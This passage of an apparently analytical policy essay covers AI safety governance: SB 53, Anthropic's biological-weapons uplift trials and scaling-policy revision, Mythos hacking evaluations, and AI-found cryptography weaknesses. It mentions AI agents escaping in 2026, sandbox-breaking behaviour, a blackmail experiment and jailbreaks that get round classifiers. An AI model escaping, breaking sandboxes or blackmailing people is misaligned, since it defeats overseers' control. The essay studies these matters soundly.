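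They list 15 goals, all process rules or institutions. Governments would set up AI institutes and keep a register of advanced models. Developers would document how their models should behave, their own and independent risk assessments, plans for reducing risks, monitoring after release, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures. The authorities could read these documents, the public could read edited versions, and courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection and incident reports. In February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals, and the United States federal government met one. SB 53 meets eight of the 15 at least in part, but leaves out the register, monitoring after release and shutdown procedures.

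Under this division, most of SB 1047's requirements were process rules, including those for audits, test records and incident reports. Its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive. A California governor cannot strike out part of an ordinary bill, so when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over his doubts about the ban, however reasonable, he also blocked the incident reports and the yearly audits due to start in January 2026. The reports and audits might have helped to resolve those doubts.

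Process rules can do more harm than Casper and colleagues suggest. They note that lawyers commonly advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may find the document, and they conclude that the law must make developers write things down. But it is much easier for a law to require a risk assessment than to require a rigorous one, and a company that fears lawsuits may respond by testing less thoroughly. SB 53 does little to prevent this because it sets no standard for the assessments.

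### Whether a law that gathers evidence escapes the dilemma

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, describe the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. It avoids fixing ineffective rules in place too early, and it gives later legislators more to go on. They call it a critical first step that should not be the final chapter. (They are not neutral judges. Their lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report. Cuéllar worked on both too, and has since joined Anthropic.)

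In the toy example from the first section, someone who puts the danger at 5% should wait only if the evidence has a better than 81% chance of settling the question in time. Suppose that chance is 50% without a disclosure law and 70% with one. With the law, the expected loss from waiting falls from about 2.5 units to about 1.5, so the law is well worth passing if it imposes little burden. But acting at once loses only 1 unit, so waiting is still the worse choice. Even if a government is right to pass a law like SB 53, it can therefore be wrong to treat that law as a substitute for deciding on stricter rules.

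SB 53 also doesn't specify what should happen once the evidence arrives. The legislature could have included an if-then commitment, such as making audits compulsory after the first serious escape. Instead, it asked for yearly recommendations on which models and companies the law should cover. When agents escaped in 2026, California had to start drafting legislation again.

Newsom's defenders can argue that the delay was useful. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, a year before the deadline for the state's rules on how to conduct them. California now has a law on standards for auditors, and more of the industry accepts outside evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they will commit to it. No catastrophe happened in between. But nobody knows whether compulsory audits would have caught the weaknesses behind the summer's escapes, and two years without a catastrophe would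 be likely even if the danger were real.

SB 53 will produce its first official evidence from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymous and will combine the reports, so the public will not learn which company or model was involved. The office may pass individual reports to the legislature and the governor, who would have to agree on any stricter law. Those reports will mostly cover incidents that developers have decided meet the law's definition.

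## Biological weapons tests and Anthropic's safety policy

SB 53 makes large developers follow the safety plans they publish, but lets them decide what to promise. Anthropic published the first such plan, its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model became able to give people serious help with weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic would either strengthen the model's protections or hold it back. In May 2025 the company had to apply the policy to a model it could not classify. Nine months later it dropped the promise to hold models back, citing this kind of uncertainty as one reason.

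### How the tests work

A company cannot test directly whether its model helps people make a biological weapon, because the test would require someone to make one. Instead, it tests knowledge, parts of the work or harmless substitutes, and looks for *uplift*, which is how much better people do with the model than with their other tools. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its Claude 4 models covers most of the methods in use.

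Knowledge tests are the quickest to run, because a company can ask hundreds of questions automatically and compare the model's answers with those of experts, but models soon score too high for the tests to be useful. Experts average 22.1% on a set of virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The model before Claude Opus 4 had already beaten them, so Anthropic learned little from Opus 4's slightly higher score. The results on a set of 33 questions about weapons were more reassuring. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17, and Anthropic had set its level of concern at 27. Two older models had each done so on 18, but specialists marked the answers by hand and Anthropic did not think the scores very reliable.

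Other tests give the model software tools and a task with many steps. On two such tasks in virology, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out a dangerous ability and a score above 80% as evidence of one. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, including from a version without its usual refusals, and then judge how much a real attacker would gain. Biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte did this with Opus 4 for three days. They reported that the model substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

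The closest thing to a direct measurement is an uplift trial, in which some people work with the model and others without it. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans.

| Tools available | Average score | Uplift |
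|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had worked out that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would increase it significantly. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, and every participant made critical mistakes. Anthropic still thought the result was too close to the limit to clear the model.

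That was reasonable, given how small the groups were. If the true averages lay at the far ends of the published margins, the uplift could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The trial was also much better suited to clearing a model than to convicting one. Since the internet group scored 25%, even perfect plans from the other group would have produced an uplift of only four, so the measured ratio could never have reached five. (Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was out of reach as well.)

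Most companies had even less evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and credits only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. When it released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic explained that the requirement also covered a model it had not yet shown to be far enough below that threshold, so an ambiguous result led to stronger safeguards. Opus 4 got them because Anthropic could not rule out the need for them, while Sonnet 4, released the same day, kept the ordinary ones.

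Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the new protections. Classifiers, AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers, began blocking a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research. Anthropic paid outsiders to report *universal jailbreaks*, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get round a model's protections. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

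These measures had fairly small drawbacks. The classifiers used a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked harmless requests. As in the toy example from the first section, a measure with small drawbacks is worth taking to prevent a large loss, even if that loss is unlikely, so Anthropic did not have to settle how dangerous the model was before deciding.

Anthropic said in its own documents that it had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards. On the same day, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the newest models might be capable of helping would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Both statements fit the test results, but Kaplan's would worry a reader much more.

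OpenAI faced the same problem in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which was the company's threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said that releasing it without the corresponding safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5 the following month and described it in almost the same words.

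The two companies' findings give each other only limited support because the companies used similar methods and even some of the same questions, since SecureBio's virology test circulates among the leading developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. If these tests overstate the danger, they will mislead every company that relies on them. They may overstate it because success on a computer may not carry over to a laboratory, where a lot depends on hands-on skill. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this concern in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, three weeks after the release of Opus 4.

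### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An experiment that could help answer it began that same month. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

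The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Both groups first had four hours of training in using AI, and the assessors did not know which group each participant's work came from. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

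| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main outcome, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters, making no difference, or multiplying it by about two and a half. The interval is wide because only nine people in the trial succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

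The secondary results suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference on the cell-growing task just missed significance (P = 0.059), and people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. That difference was significant among those who attended nearly every session, but excluding the others makes the comparison less trustworthy. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, they also devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It put the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

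Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. For the DNA task, the models often supplied wrong sequences and materials, errors that a novice is unlikely to notice.

Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can point out that models which beat experts on written tests did not measurably help beginners finish the laboratory work, even with the models' safeguards off. The real task would also be harder than the trial, which provided an equipped laboratory. Someone who thinks the danger is serious can reply that the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate, that nearly every partial measure favoured AI, and that a determined attacker would have longer than eight weeks. Both describe the results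 accurately. The worried reader has the stronger argument on the main outcome, because the trial would usually miss a doubling and so cannot rule one out. The sceptic's best evidence is the pooled estimate, which makes an average uplift of more than about 2.6 times on such tasks unlikely for the models in the trial.

Participants in the trial used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last few weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, the companies had released more capable models. Hong and colleagues warned against using the results to estimate the worst that the best models could do. If the trial had shown that Opus 4 needed no safeguards, Anthropic could have removed them, but it had already replaced the model.

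### The zone of ambiguity

Six days later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. The accompanying announcement listed what the company had hoped the original would achieve (Anthropic, 2026). The original was meant to force Anthropic to build safeguards in time, which it did in the case of the classifiers. It was also meant to encourage competitors to adopt similar policies, and several did. Finally, Anthropic expected the capability thresholds to produce agreement about the danger. When a model crossed one, the company would apply safeguards to it, then use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.

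This last part failed. Anthropic found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and biology was its main example. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to argue that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". Doubt was enough to trigger safeguards inside the company, but it made "a weak external case" for asking anyone else to take on the burden. Players in the threshold games behaved similarly when they did not know where the danger began.

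Better tests would have removed only some of the ambiguity, which Anthropic blames on the immature science of testing. The policy's threshold was whether a model could "significantly" help people, and the policy did not define that word with a number. Even if a much larger trial had fixed the uplift at exactly 1.4 times, Anthropic would not have known whether the model had crossed the threshold. The company did set figures for its written-plan trial, at 2.8 and five times, but it considered such trials much weaker guides to real attacks. To persuade competitors and governments, the threshold would have needed a figure that they had accepted beforehand.

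The announcement gives two further reasons for the revision: American politics had turned against regulating AI, and it looked impossible for one company to provide the safeguards planned for more capable models. RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

### What happened to the promise to pause

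Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how this commitment changed.

The commitment had always had an exception, in a footnote. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but it would then have to press the US government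 to act. Version 3.0 removed the commitment.

| Situation | Second version | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate safeguards are not ready | Stop training or deployment | No promise to stop; publish the reasons for going ahead |
| Competitors have weaker safeguards | Start from a high level and perhaps lower it | Start from a lower level and raise it if competitors do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
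| A model may help novices make known biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
| A more capable model needs protection from state hackers | Required of Anthropic | Recommended for the whole industry |

Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard that it already had. It also took on new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including significant ones that it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. It must publish a list of safety goals too, though these are not binding. (None of this altered its legal obligations, which it meets through a separate document written for laws such as SB 53.)

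The main justification in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

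### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had also helped to devise policies of this kind in 2023. He defended the change, arguing that a voluntary pause by one company had never been a central aim. He wished the original policy had not so strongly implied that it promised one. He and others had imagined a single threshold that a model would cross early enough to prevent serious danger, but late enough for the evidence to convince the world. His experience with Opus 4 convinced him that no such threshold existed. He argued that a company that stopped on evidence this weak would look alarmist, which would please its rivals.

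His most interesting argument is that severe consequences discourage honesty. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold may shut down the business, the people who assess the model are under pressure to find that it has not. Without that penalty, they can report the danger as they see it. This effect is real, and it applies to any if-then commitment that demands a large sacrifice. But it is also an argument against ever making such a commitment, and a promise that requires no sacrifice gives outsiders little reason to trust the company that made it.

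Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. One recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Others said that people had chosen careers because of it. Critics also argued that if Anthropic had always meant to stop only if its competitors did, it could have written that plainly. Karnofsky answered that he had expected a new kind of policy to change drastically, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

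A smaller dispute of the same kind had arisen on the day Anthropic released Opus 4. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4, the level of safeguards above ASL-3, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that it had reached ASL-3 without doing so. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and said that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention the promise's removal, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

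Anthropic has a fair defence on the wording alone. The exception was in the published text, the board could revise the policy, and the company had not released a model in breach of it. Williams and Freund nevertheless find that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding and failed to correct them. The timing also counts against the company. According to Karnofsky, its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without something like a pause. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise at about the time it began to seem that it would have to keep it. The critics are right that the commitment did not hold at that point, as an if-then commitment must to be useful.

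Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, but later came to favor it on balance. They had never thought a pause very likely. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and later used the exception, or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option because a company that relies on an exception has to argue that it is adding little to the danger, even when it is adding a lot. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. They also think that a company that says the problem can be solved only collectively should push harder for regulation.

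The evidence about biological risk was as ambiguous in February 2026 as it had been in May 2025, but the consequences of acting on it were very different. Being unable to rule out the risk was a good enough reason to run some classifiers in May 2025, but hardly anyone at Anthropic seems to have thought it a good enough reason in February 2026 to stop training models while competitors continued.

### Judging the models of 2026

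Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1 in the system card. Anthropic was more definite about Claude Mythos 5.1, a more capable model that it offers only to vetted customers, and judged that it did have CB-1 capabilities. So the company now answers yes for its newer models to the question it left open about Opus 4. This does not show that the answer was also yes for Opus 4, which was a much weaker model.

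The uncertainty is now about the higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It put Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty", and in November 2026 it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

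Knowledge tests are of little use for a question like this, so Anthropic relies on experts working with the model. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that much depends on these labour-intensive exercises, and knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results of an exercise using Mythos 5.2 with two scenarios, one of them biological. In the biological scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5 two months earlier. However, no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often mistook minor variations on existing work for new ideas.

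Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed its mind. Each model does a little better than the last, the company considers all the evidence together and decides that it is not yet enough, and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden leap in advance. Anthropic recognized part of this problem in 2025, when it declined to rely heavily on one test of Opus 4 because comparing each model with the previous one can hide when a model crosses a threshold.

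The company also seems to resolve doubt differently now. In May 2025 it treated a model that was too close to the threshold as having crossed it, but in 2026 it has treated models that may be close to CB-2 as not having crossed it. This may matter less in practice than it appears to. Version 3.0 requires a model that crosses CB-2 to have safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 on general release, already has something similar. It blocks most biology research requests and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Researchers who want the full model have to apply for access.

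In 2025 the classifiers were supposed to block only a narrow range of information. They now block more, so ordinary biologists bear a much larger share of the burden of precaution. Anthropic has tried to reduce that burden. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version, and the company says its safeguards are just as robust.

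## Claude Mythos Preview, code-breaking research and the US government

Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that its results on biological weapons made a weak case to outsiders. Its results on hacking were more persuasive. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Eight weeks later President Donald Trump, who had mostly left AI companies alone, signed an executive order seeking early access to such models. By December US officials had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause a line of research. The companies do not appear to have done so.

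### A model that Anthropic would not sell

Most large programs contain flaws that an intruder can use to read data or take over a machine. Finding a flaw takes much the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it, so a model that is good at finding flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic called Mythos Preview "strikingly capable" at finding and exploiting flaws in existing code, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The company published a 244-page description of the model but announced no plans to sell it.

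Instead, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that could use it to secure important software. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation were among the first. Anthropic later added partners whose code many others rely on. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

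This gave defenders a head start that would last only until somebody else had a similar model. On 1 September, less than five months later, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic has since opened its own programme to applications from security teams. The programme now has three levels of access and includes newer models than Mythos Preview.

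### What outside testers found

A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Tobacco companies gained by playing down a harm, but an AI company may gain by playing one up. There was a precedent, too. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of a text generator called GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of any. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, advised security staff to look past the marketing for Mythos to the operational problems it would bring. (Jowers was writing for Airbus Protect, which sells security advice, so scepticism can be good for business as well.)

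*That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, recounts that governments wanted an independent check. The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview and had run the same kind of hacking tests on models since 2023, so it could compare the new model with earlier ones. The institute called Mythos Preview a "step up" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

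Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of those at expert level. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation that no model had completed before in 3 of 10.

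With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and chance could easily produce a rise from three successes to six. But one success is enough to show that a model can do something no earlier model had done.

The more serious limitation is that the simulated networks had no security staff or monitoring. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can try ten times has a 97% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. On a well-run network, the first failure may alert the defenders. The technology journalist Tom Quinn therefore considered the question unsettled, because the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. That is a fair reading of the tests, but many real networks are badly defended, and the danger to those remains.

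The institute also raised its estimate of how fast such abilities grow, from doubling every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year) in November 2025 to doubling every 4.7 months (about 5.9-fold a year) by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. It was unclear whether the trend had steepened or the two models were a one-time jump.

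### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a "marked change" from his largely hands-off approach. He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes its terms. A developer may ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive access, and may help choose those partners.

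Agencies were to write classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers. The Treasury was to lead a clearinghouse coordinating the search for software flaws. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval before release. Other companies could now do roughly what Anthropic had done with Project Glasswing, giving the government access first.

A voluntary scheme can still put pressure on companies. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) mentions trade secrets and government purchasing, and a company that wants federal contracts may find it awkward to refuse. But the scheme is much weaker than President Joe Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order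 reviving the safety review he abolished* points out that the new scheme closely resembles the old one but is optional.

The White House described the order's purpose in general terms, saying it would modernise information systems and "harden them against external threats", as quoted in WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). The link to Mythos came from the press. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reported that concern about the model had triggered the order. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with a wish to keep up with Europe, since the European Commission had confirmed its own agreement on access to Mythos the day before.

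On 21 May, Trump abruptly called off the signing of an earlier draft of the AI executive order, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, in the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026). That draft would have given the government 90 days with each model instead of 30, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

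### Two discoveries that the public confused

Six months later, the evidence concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Much of the internet relies on older methods such as RSA, which ordinary computers cannot break in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. The US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements, and American and British authorities want organisations to switch by the start of 2031.

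In November 2026 Anthropic privately sent a 283-page paper to about 20 cryptographers who were meeting at MIT. The paper described a quantum attack that an unreleased Claude model had found on the mathematics behind some of the new cryptographic methods. The attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to CNN's *Inside the 'horrible game of telephone' that set off panic*. Before Anthropic published the paper on 30 November, a rumour spread that the model had broken RSA, and Elon Musk repeated it to nearly 240 million followers. Companies spent a weekend making emergency plans. When the paper came out, the cryptographers who had reviewed it said the new standards were in no practical danger.

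Two days later, the NSA, the US agency responsible for code-breaking and protecting government communications, issued a statement on a different matter with two other federal bodies. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA alone called the threat "significant" and urged an immediate switch to the new methods.

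ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented this as a disagreement, but also quoted a security researcher, Steve Povolny, who thought the two statements answered different questions. Spies can store encrypted data today and decrypt it once they know how. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is to add the number of years the data must stay secret to the number of years that switching to a new encryption method will take. If the total is longer than the time until somebody can break the old method, some of the data is already at risk. A hospital that needs three years to switch, and whose records must stay private for 20, has a problem if somebody can break the old method within the next 23 years, so it should start now even if the threat is not immediate.

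### The request to pause

The NSA had already asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on breaking cryptography and leave such work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The New York Times reported the request in early December. The NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about it.

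On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention the NSA's request or announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) described this as apparent confirmation that the research was continuing. The companies may still have partly met the request. Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB News, citing American and British newspapers, reported that OpenAI had told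 its researchers to stop work that could break encryption and had concentrated it in smaller groups.

The companies borrowed their argument from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about publishing a discovery, but distinguishes it from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic method because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so research that attacks a method is also how people learn that it is safe. No one can assume, either, that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The cryptographer Matthew Green had similarly argued in July, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that there could be no better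 time for AI to get good at breaking new cryptographic methods, because the world is in the middle of choosing them.

There is a reasonable case for pausing research on the old methods. A discovery helps defenders mainly by showing that they need to switch, and by December that was widely known. Another way to break the old methods would add little to the warning, but thieves could steal it from the companies' computers before the switch was complete. Goldwasser's and Green's argument is much stronger for research on the new methods, where a weakness would change what people should switch to. A pause that covered only the old methods, and ended when most organisations had replaced them, would avoid most of Goldwasser's objection. It would still depend on a guess that rivals are not close behind. If they are, research on the old methods would at least show which systems to replace first.

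### What outsiders can check

Some cryptographic discoveries are harder for outsiders to check than others, even when the researchers publish everything. In July, Anthropic described two attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One broke a weakened version of HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, in a few hours. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on Green's blog, explains that anyone could run the code and see whether it worked. The other was a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. This kind of speed-up is harder to check because, even if a computer verifies a proof that the method works, experts still have to confirm that the theorem is the relevant one. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) adds that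 even a verified proof may not have the security consequences that people attribute to it.

Outsiders have no code to run or theorem to read for the December findings, so they have to rely on testimony, some of it good. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately, and Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". But British and American agencies work closely together, so his view may not be an independent check.

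Outsiders can also watch what the informed parties do. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, moved its deadline for the switch from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information", according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Hurrying a switch costs money, so, like the early payments in the threshold games, it is better evidence than words alone that these companies believe the findings matter. The new dates don't show how much easier an attack has become or which systems are weakest.

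Outsiders have to take the reassurances on trust as well. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the dates of discovery, so nobody outside can tell whether that took days or months. They could have made the claim checkable later by publishing a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a document, on the day of each discovery. Anyone who later reads the document can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the document existed on that date. Random text has to be added before the hash is computed, to prevent people from testing guesses at the contents. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson left it out when he posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's unpublished paper on 29 November, and by the next morning somebody had worked out the title, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

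Because of the confusion, cryptocurrency prices plunged, shares in security firms soared, and a US official told people they did not have to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). James Lyne, head of the security training company SANS Institute, told CNN he wished the AI companies had been quicker to deny that encryption was dead. Anthropic had a defensible reason to let experts read the paper first, but it could have said two weeks earlier that the paper had nothing to do with RSA.

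### Why officials acted

One explanation is that this evidence could be demonstrated. If a model finds a flaw in a browser, a tester can show the browser's maker a working attack, which ends most of the argument about whether the flaw is real. Nobody could do the equivalent for a biological weapon. The cryptography findings suggest that the demonstration need not be public, since the government acted on discoveries that few outsiders had seen. But reproducibility is not enough. Researchers could rerun the blackmail experiment, but it showed only what models did in a fictional office, whereas a browser flaw threatens everyone who uses the browser, including the government.

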